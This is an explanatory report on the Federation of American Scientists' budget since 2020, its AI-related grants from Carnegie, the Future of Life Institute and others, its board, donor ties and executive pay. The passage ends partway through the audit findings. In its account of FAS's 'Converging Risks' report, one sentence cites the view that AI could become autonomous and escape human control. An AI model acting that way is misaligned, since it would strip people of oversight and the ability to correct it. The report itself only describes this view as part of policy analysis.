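# Who funds and governs the Federation of American Scientists: budget, AI grants, board and donor influence since 2020

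## What FAS is and how its budget grew after 2020

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit science-policy organisation in Washington, D.C. Scientists and engineers who had worked on the atomic bomb in the wartime Manhattan Project founded it in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists and renamed it a few weeks later. They lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States and for international control. FAS then stayed small for decades; in the early 1970s its president was its only employee. Before 2020 it was best known for two projects. The Nuclear Information Project estimates how many warheads each nuclear-armed country has and publishes the counts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Project on Government Secrecy, which Steven Aftergood ran until 2021, campaigned against excessive classification and posted government documents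 that were hard to find elsewhere.

FAS still counts warheads, but it now also drafts policy proposals, places experts in government jobs and works on wildfire, extreme heat, clean energy and education research. In February 2026 it opened a centre on regulation and climate (*FAS Launches New "Center for Regulatory Ingenuity" to Modernize American Governance*, 2026). The FY2024 mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Federation of American Scientists* lists seven priority domains, from nuclear weapons to education, without mentioning AI. Yet chief executive Daniel Correa's letter in the 2025 annual report named the effects of AI on biological risk and nuclear weapons among the year's main challenges.

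### How to read the accounts

Most public information about FAS's money comes from its Form 990, the annual return in which a US nonprofit reports income, spending, directors and top salaries to the tax authority. FAS's fiscal year (FY) runs from July to June and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2024 ended in June 2024.

Donors give on different terms. A restricted grant pays only for the purpose the donor names, often within a fixed period. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* page lists a 12-month, $55,000 project grant from October 2024 for developing staff managers. General operating support is money that FAS may spend as it sees fit. Under fiscal sponsorship, FAS receives and manages money for an outside project that has no legal entity of its own, so the project's income and costs appear in FAS's accounts.

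The figures below come from ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns. Net assets are what FAS owned at the end of the year minus what it owed.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2018 | 1.5 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 5.1 |
| FY2019 | 2.2 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 5.9 |
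| FY2020 | 6.8 | 2.9 | +3.9 | 9.1 |
| FY2021 | 3.6 | 4.9 | −1.3 | 7.9 |
| FY2022 | 28.9 | 8.4 | +20.5 | 28.3 |
| FY2023 | 11.5 | 18.3 | −6.9 | 21.5 |
| FY2024 | 29.4 | 27.2 | +2.2 | 31.7 |

The series stops at FY2024. A return for FY2025 seems to exist, because Charity Navigator cites one in its ratings, but ProPublica has not added it.

### Why revenue jumps and spending climbs

Revenue fell by almost half in FY2021, rose eightfold in FY2022, dropped 60% in FY2023 and then more than doubled, while spending rose every year.

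Much of this comes from a US accounting rule that requires nonprofits to record a donor's unconditional promise as revenue in the year of the promise, even if they receive and spend the money over several years. If a foundation promises $3 million for a three-year project that costs $1 million a year, the recipient reports $3 million of revenue and a $2 million surplus in the first year. It then reports no revenue and a $1 million deficit in each of the next two years, even though the project is running as planned.

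FAS's FY2022 looks like the first year of that project on a larger scale. FAS recorded $28.8 million in contributions, spent $8.4 million, and added $20.5 million to its net assets. In FY2023 it more than doubled its spending while recording far less new income, and reported a $6.9 million deficit. Either booking grants up front or receiving a few very large gifts in full at the start would produce this pattern, and the totals on the return don't show which happened. The distinction matters little for judging FAS's size, because in both cases one year's income pays for several years' work.

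Federal awards usually follow a different rule. When a recipient must incur approved costs to earn a grant, it records revenue only as it incurs them. In May 2023, during FY2023, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) awarded FAS an agreement worth $39.1 million. FAS reported revenue of $11.5 million for that year, so it cannot have booked the whole award at once.

The FY2023 deficit also resulted from an error in how FAS recorded its contributions. FAS's management put the error at $7,997,654 and said it had corrected it in the FY2024 accounts, according to a statement in *Finding 563872 (2024-002)* on ProcurementExpress, a website that republishes federal audit filings. If all of that money was FY2023 income, FAS had a surplus of about $1.1 million that year instead of a $6.9 million deficit, and its revenue was closer to $19.5 million.

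The correction also explains why the table shows net assets rising by $10.2 million in FY2024, when the surplus that year was only $2.2 million. The surplus plus the $8.0 million correction equals the increase to within about $5,000.

The timing of pledges and at least one large mistake therefore distort FAS's reported revenue. It fell by 60% from FY2022 to FY2023, even though FAS was hiring fast and its spending more than doubled. Spending instead tracks the people and projects that FAS pays for. Non-executive wages rose from $1.0 million in FY2020 to $10.1 million in FY2024, and total spending rose about ninefold over the same period.

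FAS had $31.7 million in net assets at the end of FY2024. This total includes restricted grants that FAS had recorded but not yet spent, so it is a poor guide to how much money management could use freely.

But spending is also a flawed measure, because it includes money that passes through FAS to people who work elsewhere. That money accounted for a good part of the growth in spending.

### What the money went on

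In *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team*, FAS attributed its "rapid growth" to more philanthropic support and wider recognition from government agencies. Most of the programmes that grew were new.

The Day One Project came first, in January 2020. It turns outside experts' ideas into short policy memos that an administration could act on, originally with the first day of the next presidential term in mind. FAS published 47 of these memos in the year covered by the *FAS Annual Report 2023*. In the report, FAS also traces several federal spending decisions to the project, including $500 million for regional technology hubs and the initial $3.2 million for ARPA-I, an infrastructure research agency whose design FAS says participants refined at a Day One workshop in 2020. These are FAS's own claims about its influence, and many other groups lobbied for the hubs. The project is still the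 most likely reason FAS's spending rose from $2.9 million to $4.9 million in FY2021, since the other big programme had barely begun.

That programme is the Talent Hub, which finds scientists and technologists for temporary jobs in federal agencies. Its Impact Fellowship started in March 2021. The first fellow, John Whitmer, went to the research arm of the Department of Education, where one of his projects was to evaluate whether AI could score a national school exam, as he recounts in *I’ve always been around people who make a living by caring*, an interview on FAS's website. More than 100 fellows have followed. Some take an IPA assignment, a temporary federal post under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 whose holder can stay on an outside employer's payroll. When FAS is that employer, a fellow who sits at a government desk and reports to a government manager still adds a full salary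 to FAS's spending. (Who should pay such people is a matter of dispute.)

By FY2023, talent programmes were FAS's largest activity by spending. Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, a profile drawn from the tax return, lists $10.5 million for talent programmes, $2.2 million for fiscal sponsorship and $1.2 million for government innovation. Impala does not label the sums, but they are almost certainly expenses, because nonprofits have to report what they spend on their three largest programmes. Talent programmes would then account for 57% of the year's $18.3 million in expenses, and about $4.4 million would remain for everything else, including the nuclear work, the Day One Project and the head office.

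Sources differ on how many fellows that money funded. The annual report gives 71 placements for FY2023, while the tax return, as excerpted in Cause IQ's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, gives 50. The two counts may cover different groups, since the return refers only to federal agencies and the report to government as a whole.

Fiscal sponsorship added outside projects to FAS's budget. FLi Sci, for example, pays school and college students from poor families to do their own research. In an interview with its founder, FAS said the project joined its sponsorship programme to raise money in ways it could not alone. Gifts to such a project count as FAS revenue, and the students' stipends count as FAS spending, although the project has its own purpose.

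FAS's education policy work also grew. FAS co-leads the Alliance for Learning Innovation, a coalition that lobbies for more federal research on schooling. The coalition championed a $30 million pilot for a new education research centre in the FY2023 federal budget. That money went to the government's programme and did not pass through FAS. The tax data don't list FAS's education spending separately, and some of it is probably included in the talent figure, since Whitmer and other fellows worked on education.

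The Federation of American Scientists (2025) announced its acquisition of MetroLab Network, a nonprofit that connects city governments with universities, on 2 June 2025. That was the last month of FY2025, too late for the acquisition to explain any of the figures in the table. MetroLab brought its director, a network of 82 local governments and more than 120 universities, and several running programmes, including the Civic Innovation Challenge and the Mobility Center of Excellence. One of its board members also joined FAS's board. The deal gave FAS a foothold in state and local policy when its federal business was in trouble.

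### Federal money and the upheaval of 2025

A nonprofit that spends $750,000 or more of federal grant money in a year must commission a special audit and file it with the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a government database. ProcurementExpress' *Federation of American Scientists* lists such audits for FAS for FY2024 and FY2025, but none for FY2023. This suggests that FAS stayed below the threshold in FY2023 and that private donors covered most of the $10.5 million talent programme.

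FAS spent $4.16 million of federal money in FY2024, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358091*. That was about 15% of its total spending. If FAS spent almost no federal money in FY2023, federal money made up nearly half of the increase in total spending between the two years. Its federal spending rose to $7.19 million in FY2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843*.

The whole FY2024 sum and $7.05 million of the FY2025 sum came from a single USDA programme, the Regional Food Business Centers. The rest of the FY2025 sum was $125,561 from the National Science Foundation and $8,616 for highway research. Both lines were new that year and match the subjects of MetroLab's programmes, so they probably came with the acquisition.

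The USDA money pays for fellows. Under the agreement in HigherGov's *AM230100RFBCC001*, FAS was to recruit 35 people for USDA, employ each for at least 90 days and then send them to the department on IPA assignments. USDA helped to choose the fellows, approved their training and supervised their work. FAS paid for their salaries, travel and training, and had to manage a contract for conferences. USDA's *AMS Investment to Support Coordination of Food Systems Transformation Resources* (2023) describes the scheme as help for the department's food business centres and a separate food infrastructure programme. The agreement was due to run until December 2027. Pandemic relief laws supplied $28.2 million of the $39.1 million, or 72%, so FAS could not expect the funding to be renewed.

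On 15 July 2025, two weeks into FY2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins ended the programme. USDA's *Termination of Regional Food Business Centers Programs* (2025) describes it as a Biden-era creation without long-term financing. The department said it would honour existing grants to farmers and food businesses and repurpose any remaining money. FAS had spent about $11.2 million under the agreement by the end of June 2025, leaving roughly $28 million undrawn.

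FAS very likely lost most of that, but the evidence is indirect. USDA's announcement covers the regional centres and does not name FAS. The fellows also supported the infrastructure programme, which the announcement did not change, so some of them may have stayed on. HigherGov lists the agreement as ongoing, but it last updated that record in July 2023, two years before the termination. The FY2026 audit, due by the end of March 2027, should show whether FAS lost the money.

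The loss would be large, but FAS would survive it. At $7 million a year, the USDA agreement was bigger than FAS's whole FY2021 budget, but most of the spending it supported was the fellows' pay and costs, which end when the fellowships do. The damage to the Talent Hub's business may be worse, since it relies on federal agencies wanting to host fellows. Correa called the year's shifts in federal funding and priorities "seismic". FAS has also advertised fellowships outside Washington. Its notice for an *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow* describes a programme that serves federal and state governments, and another vacancy offers 24 months in a state labour department.

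## Who pays for the AI and emerging-technology work

Two donors made the largest known grants for FAS's AI work. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has supported FAS since at least 2004, committed $2.0 million in June 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on the risks of advanced AI, committed $1.5 million in September 2024. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, has also funded FAS, but its known grants paid for biosecurity and immigration policy.

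The table groups the main grants by the donor's stated purpose. Some figures come from Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, which compiles donors' tax returns. These show what each donor paid in a year, which can be less than it promised. A dash means the duration is unknown.

| Purpose | Donor | Date | Sum | Duration | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Carnegie | June 2024 | $2,000,000 | 36 months | AI and nuclear command and control |
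| AI | FLI | September 2024 | $1,500,000 | 18 months | AI's effects on global risk |
| Related technology | Carnegie | September 2025 | $500,000 | 24 months | Technologies that could find mobile nuclear launchers |
| Related technology | Horizon Institute | 2023 | $543,982 | – | "Fellowship Grant" |
| Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $175,000 | – | Science advice for the Biological Weapons Convention |
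| Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $480,000 | 2 years | A fellowship |
| Immigration | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $600,000 | 2 years | High-skilled immigration policy |
| Immigration | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $352,150 | – | High-skilled immigration policy |
| Immigration | Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2023 | $1,011,000 | – | Policy development and advocacy |
| General support | Sergey Brin Family Foundation | 2024 | $500,000 | – | General operating support |
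| General support | Hewlett Foundation | 2024 | $250,000 | – | General operating support, in two payments |

### What FLI's $1.5 million paid for

FLI, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, gave FAS $1.5 million for broader work on AI and global risk. In *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), FAS said it would study how AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. It planned expert workshops, "policy sprints and fellows", commissioned research and a global summit in Washington in 2026. FLI's grant page lists the same amount and purpose.

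FAS delivered most of this. According to *Converging Risks* (2026), the project's final report, FAS held six roundtables and six briefings for policymakers, plus one briefing for the press. Separate roundtables covered nuclear command, biosecurity, cybersecurity and military decision-making. A fifth covered artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), and the sixth covered all the fields together. More than 300 people attended the workshops.

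*Converging Risks* describes three views of where AI is heading: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and that it could become autonomous and escape human control. FAS recommends policies that would help under more than one of these views, such as giving government the staff and tools to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The report credits FLI's funding and says the views in it are the authors' own.

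The Federation of American Scientists (2026) launched the report on 20 May 2026 at a gala in Washington's International Spy Museum, with a panel discussion and awards for AI policy. More than 200 people came, according to an FAS staff member. The gala seems to have replaced the planned global summit, since FAS presented it as the project's conclusion and the politicians on its guest list were all members of Congress.

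### Carnegie's larger and more technical grants

Carnegie's 2024 grant of $2.0 million is bigger than FLI's, but less of it may go to work on AI. According to Carnegie's list of grants to FAS, the money supports the Nuclear Information Project, the FAS team that counts warheads, in investigating how nuclear-armed states command and control their weapons and in training new analysts to work from open sources. FAS and others should then be able to use the published research to analyse what AI does, or might do, in those systems. Most of the early work is therefore nuclear research, and counting the whole grant as AI money overstates the AI part.

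Carnegie publishes the purposes and amounts of its grants separately. Its project list shows one grant to FAS in 2024, and its list of amounts shows $2,000,000 for that year, so the two entries almost certainly describe the same grant. That is more than the combined $1.95 million listed for 2006 to 2022.

In September 2025 Carnegie made a second technology grant, giving $500,000 for a study of how close new sensors and software are to reliably tracking mobile nuclear launchers, according to *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies and Mobile Nuclear Launch Systems* (2025). Some nuclear-armed states put missiles on trucks or submarines so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a first strike. If an enemy could track them reliably, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate. FAS shares the project with the British American Security Information Council,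 a think tank, and has not said how they divide the money. Neither Carnegie nor FAS mentions AI in describing the grant, so it belongs under related technology rather than AI, although AI could well help to analyse satellite images and other sensor data.

FLI's grant averaged $1.0 million a year over its term, and Carnegie's AI grant averaged about $0.67 million. At their peak, the two together provided about 6% as much a year as FAS spent in FY2024, which was $27.2 million. FLI's project has ended, while one of Carnegie's two grants runs until mid-2027 and the other until that autumn.

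### Who pays for the AI safety fellowship

FAS also runs a part-time fellowship for people who want to turn an idea about AI safety into government policy. FAS has not named the funder in its public notices for either cohort.

The first cohort ran from January to June 2025. Its notice offered each fellow $5,000 for about five hours' work a week, with a possible $1,000 merit award. The Aspen Institute's technology policy programme provided training and helped fellows plan how to get their proposals adopted, but it is unclear from the notice whether Aspen also contributed money. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced the six policy memos that six fellows produced, on subjects such as a national centre for AI reliability and the risks of AI in nuclear command.

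The second cohort runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. Its notice, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, keeps the $5,000 stipend and adds travel money for a retreat in California and a closing event in Washington. The notice does not mention Aspen, and FAS staff now provide the training. FAS received more than 3,700 applications, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). One fellow proposes that federally funded research centres check AI models against the government's classified cybersecurity benchmarks.

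FLI may have funded the first cohort, since its grant was to cover fellows and the cohort fell within the grant's 18 months. But FAS describes the fellowship as a partnership with Aspen and doesn't mention FLI. FAS could also have paid for such a small programme from general support. Stipends for six fellows come to $30,000, although staff time, training and events must have cost more.

FLI is less likely to have funded the second cohort, which began four months after the FLI project closed. FLI would have needed to make a new grant or let FAS carry over unspent money. The funder could equally be a foundation that has not yet reported its 2026 grants. Donors' tax returns for 2026 will not appear until well into 2027, so FAS is the only likely source for the funder's name before the fellowship ends.

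### Open Philanthropy's grants

None of Open Philanthropy's four known grants to FAS came from its AI programme, although its link to FAS attracts attention because of its role in AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The first was a $175,000 grant in 2020 to examine whether the Biological Weapons Convention should have a scientific advisory body. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $480,000 for a biosecurity fellowship. Biosecurity overlaps with AI safety because AI models may help people design or make pathogens, but neither grant description mentions AI. The other two grants, $600,000 in 2021 and $352,150 in 2023, supported FAS's work on immigration policy for highly skilled workers. Since hospitals and universities benefit from such immigration as well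 as AI companies, it makes little sense to count these grants as AI funding.

The four awards total $1.61 million, but Grantable's compilation shows that Good Ventures paid FAS $1.81 million in 2022 and 2023 alone. Even if Good Ventures paid all four awards in those two years, at least $200,000 was for something else. The unexplained amount is probably larger, because FAS would normally have received the 2020 grant and part of the 2021 grants before 2022. It could include a grant for AI work. The compilation shows no Good Ventures payment to FAS in 2024 and does not cover later years.

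Open Philanthropy Action Fund made two further payments in 2023, totalling $1,011,000. The fund is a separate legal entity with much the same leadership. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tuna as its president and Moskovitz as a director, along with Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger. The fund is a social welfare organisation, a type of nonprofit that can lobby more freely than a charity but whose donors get no tax deduction. Its grantees may spend its money on lobbying, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. A private foundation such as Good Ventures may not earmark grants for lobbying.

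That probably explains why FAS received money from both. Kindora, a website that profiles grantmakers, lists the purpose of the fund's support for FAS as "immigration policy development and advocacy". The payments therefore seem to have continued the immigration work in a form that allowed lobbying.

### The Horizon Institute's payment

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which prepares experts in AI and biotechnology for policy jobs, paid FAS $543,982 in 2023. That was more than twice what it gave TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. Cause IQ lists the purpose of the FAS payment only as "Fellowship Grant".

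The money most likely covered the pay and costs of Horizon fellows whom FAS employed or hosted, since FAS already did this kind of work through its Talent Hub. *Converging Risks* lists a Horizon fellow at FAS among its contributors, so the relationship seems to have lasted. Some of the 2023 fellows may have worked on AI and others on biotechnology, but there is no public breakdown of the payment between the two fields.

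Horizon also connects FAS to Open Philanthropy indirectly. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, 39% of the $30.1 million listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Part of Horizon's payment to FAS may therefore have come from Good Ventures, though Horizon chose to send it to FAS.

### General support that could reach AI

FAS can spend general operating support on AI without disclosing it to outsiders. The largest such grant in 2024 was $500,000 from the family foundation of Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The Hewlett Foundation, a longtime source of general support, paid $250,000 that year. Including smaller gifts, payments that donors labelled general support totalled about $845,000, or 3% of FAS's annual spending. That could pay for several AI policy staff, but FAS also needs unrestricted money for fundraising, rent and other costs that project grants often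 don't fully cover.

Some restricted grants are broad enough to include AI. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid $823,219 in 2024 to bring scientists and engineers into contact with federal policymakers. Effective Ventures, a charity associated with effective altruism, gave $26,078 for "reducing existential risks", which could mean AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The Packard Foundation gave $250,000 in 2025 for "shaping the future of science and technology". Packard's three other grants in 2025 and 2026 were for a scientific leadership retreat and a project that tracks changes to federal datasets.

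### AI money as a share of the whole

Grantable traces $53.7 million from 56 donors between 2020 and 2024. The donors behind the AI grants account for little of it.

| Donor | Paid in 2020–2024 ($m) | Share of traced money |
|---|---|---|
| Walton Family Foundation | 18.4 | 34.3% |
| Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation | 4.8 | 9.0% |
| New Venture Fund | 4.0 | 7.4% |
| Good Ventures | 1.8 | 3.4% |
| Carnegie Corporation | 1.2 | 2.2% |
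| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 1.0 | 1.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | 0.75 | 1.4% |
| Horizon Institute | 0.54 | 1.0% |
| 48 other donors | 21.2 | 39.4% |

The Walton Family Foundation, set up by the family behind Walmart, is FAS's biggest private donor. It gave more than a third of the total, for work that appears to have little to do with AI. In 2024 it paid $13.0 million to "expand and evaluate" the Community Funding Accelerator, whose name suggests local funding. It gave another $2.4 million to the Alliance for Learning Innovation, an education coalition that FAS helps lead.

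The two AI projects received $1.6 million of the about $23.0 million in traced payments for 2024, with $850,000 from Carnegie and $750,000 from FLI. That is 7% of the year's traced money, compared with 67% from Walton. The same $1.6 million is 3% of the traced money for all five years, and this share would rise to 4% if all of Horizon's payment went to AI. These percentages are minimums because smaller donors may have made earlier grants for AI.

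Good Ventures and the Action Fund together supplied 5.2%. Adding all of Horizon's payment brings the figure to 6.3%. Open Philanthropy has also paid some of its grants through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages giving accounts for wealthy donors. That foundation gave FAS $1.6 million over the period. Even if all of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which is unlikely, the total would be only 9.3%.

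### What donors' tax returns miss

FAS reported about $78 million in contributions in its returns for FY2020–2024, so the compilation covers roughly 69% of them. If FAS's $8.0 million recording error left out income from FY2023, contributions were closer to $86 million and the compilation covers only 62%.

Government money explains part of the gap. Form 990 counts government grants as contributions, but they don't appear in foundations' tax returns. The compilation therefore leaves out the USDA agreement, the largest federal grant in FAS's history according to Impala's excerpt from the tax return. It also omits gifts from individuals and money from companies. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is legally a company and files no public list of grants. The compilation includes $373,319 from a separate Schmidt charity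 in 2022, but the couple may have given much more through the company.

The two sets of accounts also cover different periods and record grants at different times. FAS announced FLI's award in September 2024, early in FAS's FY2025, so FLI's $750,000 payment is in the compilation but probably not in the $78 million. Carnegie made its AI grant in June 2024, the last month of FY2024. FAS may have recorded the full $2.0 million at once, while Carnegie's return shows only the $850,000 it had paid.

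The figures for Carnegie and FLI are consistent with the donors' own pages once instalments are counted. The totals for Walton, Moore and the New Venture Fund come only from Grantable. The New Venture Fund also manages money for other donors, so it is unclear who decided to give FAS the $4.0 million in 2021. Purpose labels can also be unhelpful. The National Philanthropic Trust, which manages giving accounts as the Silicon Valley foundation does, listed a $25,000 payment to FAS in 2024 under "religion".

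The untraced $24 million could therefore include AI money, but the amount FAS spent in the earlier years limits how much AI policy work that money can have paid for then. In FY2023, AI policy probably had to share the roughly $4.4 million that FAS spent outside its three largest programmes. The limit does not apply to fellows who worked on AI inside government, because their pay would have been part of the talent budget.

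## The board, the chief executive and financial oversight

FAS's board has the final legal say over the organisation, and no donor has a right to a seat on it. In its FY2021 Form 990, which the website Siviq reproduces, FAS reported that it had no voting members, that nobody outside the board could appoint a director, and that no outsider had to approve the board's decisions. The existing directors therefore choose new ones.

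FAS members elected half the board until 11 May 2005, when they agreed to give up that right, according to the FAS Public Interest Report's *FAS Votes* (2005). FAS argued that the change would make directors easier and cheaper to recruit. It also wanted a board that could help in "finding resources", so it has expected directors to help raise funds for at least two decades.

### What the board controls

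Under US state law, a nonprofit's board is responsible for the whole organisation, and directors must put its interests before their own. Boards usually hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget, oversee the audit and deal with conflicts of interest. They normally leave other hiring, day-to-day management and individual policy papers to staff.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Board of Directors* describes the board's job as advising on "opportunities to pursue" and ways of having an impact, and holding FAS to its shared vision. Directors could therefore push FAS towards AI or away from it. They are unlikely to edit its memos, as the FY2021 return puts each director's work at between half an hour and an hour a week.

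Donors' conditions also limit how the board can use the budget. At the end of FY2021, these conditions applied to $4.8 million, or 62%, of FAS's net assets.

New directors serve three-year terms. The terms must be renewable, because some directors have stayed far longer, but it is unclear whether there is a limit. FAS said in its FY2021 return that it provides its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy on request.

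### Who sits on the board

The board has 11 directors, counting Kumar Garg and Matt Lira, who are not listed on FAS's web page. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced their three-year terms on 30 March 2026. The board had elected Garg in September 2025 and Lira in January 2026.

| Director | Role | On the board since | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilman Louie | Chair | 2009 or earlier | Venture investor; chief executive of America's Frontier Fund; former head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund serving US intelligence agencies |
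| John Bailey | Vice chair | FY2023 | Fellow at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and American Enterprise Institute; adviser in the George W. Bush White House |
| Daniel Gerstein | Secretary | FY2019 or earlier | Former acting head of science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security |
| Søren Elbech | Treasurer | After FY2024 | Former treasurer of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank |
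| Catherine Lotrionte | Member | FY2019 or earlier | Lawyer and cybersecurity scholar; formerly at the CIA |
| Jim Gates | Member | 2024 | Theoretical physicist at the University of Maryland; served on President Obama's science council |
| Theresa Mayer | Member | 2024 | Electrical engineer; vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Allison Scott | Member | 2024 | Education researcher; chief executive of the Kapor Foundation |
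| Tom Schenk | Member | After FY2024 | Former chief data officer of Chicago |
| Kumar Garg | Member | September 2025 | President of Renaissance Philanthropy; former White House science official |
| Matt Lira | Member | January 2026 | Head of Invest America; former adviser to House Republican leaders Eric Cantor and Kevin McCarthy |

On 30 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists announced that Louie would step down as chair on 1 January 2027 and become chair emeritus, an advisory role. The board elected Garg as interim chair, even though Garg had joined only 13 months earlier and Bailey was already vice chair. One of Garg's first tasks will be to find more directors.

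Few of the board's 11 members come from scientific research. Gates and Mayer made their careers in physics and engineering research, while most of the others come from government, investment or philanthropy. Bailey and Lira worked for Republicans, and Garg and Gates served under Obama. None of the 11 is known mainly for work on nuclear arms control, the subject that established FAS's reputation.

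The board has some experience of AI policy but little of AI research. Louie served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. FAS's *Board Update* notes that Bailey has also worked on AI policy. Mayer oversees research at a university with a large AI faculty, but her own field is nanotechnology. No director specialises in building AI models or testing their safety. Unless Garg recruits such a specialist, the board will have even less AI experience after Louie leaves.

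### How the board changed

The board was once larger and had more nuclear specialists. ProPublica's copy of the FY2015 return lists 18 directors, including Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear weapons. It also lists Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir.

Ten directors left in September 2015, including Sagan and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Garwin was no longer listed by then. The return gives no reason for the departures, but ten in one month look more like a planned reduction, or several terms ending together, than separate resignations.

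The six remaining directors were Louie, Thiel, vice chair Rosina Bierbaum, Stephen Hamblen, Rodney Nichols and Jan Lodal. Thiel had left by FY2019, before FAS's rapid growth and its AI grants. The board had seven members by then, including Gerstein, Lotrionte and Don Lebell, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation. Lebell later died at 95, as FAS reported in *On the Passing of FAS Board Member Don Lebell*.

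The board stayed small while FAS grew. It had six directors when revenue jumped in FY2022, and five of them had served alongside Louie since at least FY2019. Bailey first appears in the FY2023 return. Gates, Mayer and Scott joined in June 2024, when Bierbaum, an environmental scientist, left after more than 20 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Tech Leaders Jim Gates, Theresa Mayer, and Allison Scott* (2024).

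Elbech and Schenk joined after the FY2024 return. Schenk's background in city data suggests that he is the director who came from MetroLab.

### Directors' ties to donors

The clearest ties are to Eric Schmidt. He has backed America's Frontier Fund, which Louie runs and which invests in technology it considers important to national security. Schmidt also chaired the AI commission on which Louie served. Garg used to work at Schmidt Futures, although FAS's announcement of his election does not mention that job.

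Garg works at Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps donors plan and fund science projects. According to FAS's announcement, he specialises in bringing several donors together to support one programme. That makes him useful to FAS, which depends on grants, but his work could also overlap with its fundraising.

Two other directors work in philanthropy. Scott works at the Kapor Foundation, which makes grants and invests to widen access to technology careers. Bailey is a fellow at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Andrew Carnegie founded both Mayer's university and the Carnegie Corporation, the largest known funder of FAS's AI work, but the two institutions are separate.

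FAS directors, principal officers and key employees sign a statement each year agreeing to follow its conflict-of-interest policy. A director with an interest in a proposed deal may present to the board but must then leave for the discussion and vote. The chair can appoint a disinterested person to look for alternatives. If there is no better deal without a conflict, the disinterested directors decide by majority vote whether the original deal is fair and in FAS's interest.

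This works best for something like a consulting contract, where the board can compare prices. It is harder to apply to a grant, since the question there is seldom whether someone else would offer the same money on better terms. A director's former job at a donor might not count as a conflict at all. In the FY2021 return, FAS reported no family or business relationships among its directors, officers and key employees, but that question does not cover ordinary links to donors. (Whether such links have affected FAS's policy work is a separate matter.)

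### Daniel Correa's appointment and pay

Daniel Correa joined FAS in 2019 to launch the Day One Project. He had worked at Stanford University and on innovation policy in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Garg also worked. In January 2021 he became acting president after Ali Nouri left to join the Biden administration, and the board then made Correa chief executive. According to *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*, the job covers FAS's vision, budget, operations and communications. Correa therefore has much more day-to-day control over the policy agenda than any director.

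His pay rose sharply in his second year in charge. The table uses figures from ProPublica's database. "Other compensation" includes benefits such as retirement contributions and health insurance. Organizations report pay on Form 990 by calendar year, so the FY2024 row should cover 2023.

| Fiscal year | Head of FAS | Reported pay | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 | Ali Nouri | $148,750 | $9,375 | $158,125 |
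| FY2021 | Ali Nouri | $169,848 | $12,861 | $182,709 |
| FY2022 | Daniel Correa | $208,481 | $10,199 | $218,680 |
| FY2023 | Daniel Correa | $581,221 | $22,233 | $603,454 |
| FY2024 | Daniel Correa | $529,209 | $81,081 | $610,290 |

Correa's reported pay fell by about $52,000 in FY2024, but his other compensation rose by more, so his total compensation grew by 1%. That total was more than twice that of the next-highest-paid employee. According to Siviq, FAS's top pay is higher than at 91% of similar nonprofits, though Siviq does not define that group.

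FAS was also a much larger organisation by then. Nouri's package equalled 5.5% of total spending in FY2020, and Correa's equalled 2.2% in FY2024. But growth does not fully explain the timing, because Correa's package almost tripled between FY2022 and FY2023, while spending slightly more than doubled.

The board's audit and finance committee sets the chief executive's pay. In its FY2021 tax return, FAS said that the committee compares salaries for similar jobs at similar organisations and keeps a record of its decision. Under US tax rules, a nonprofit that follows this process properly is in a stronger position if the tax authority challenges the pay as excessive. The last review FAS reported in that return was in June 2020, before Correa took over. FAS has not publicly explained the later increase in pay.

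### What the auditors found

The FY2024 audit found a material weakness, a flaw in financial controls that could let a large error into the accounts without anyone catching it in time. It also found a significant deficiency, which is less severe but still important enough to report to the board.

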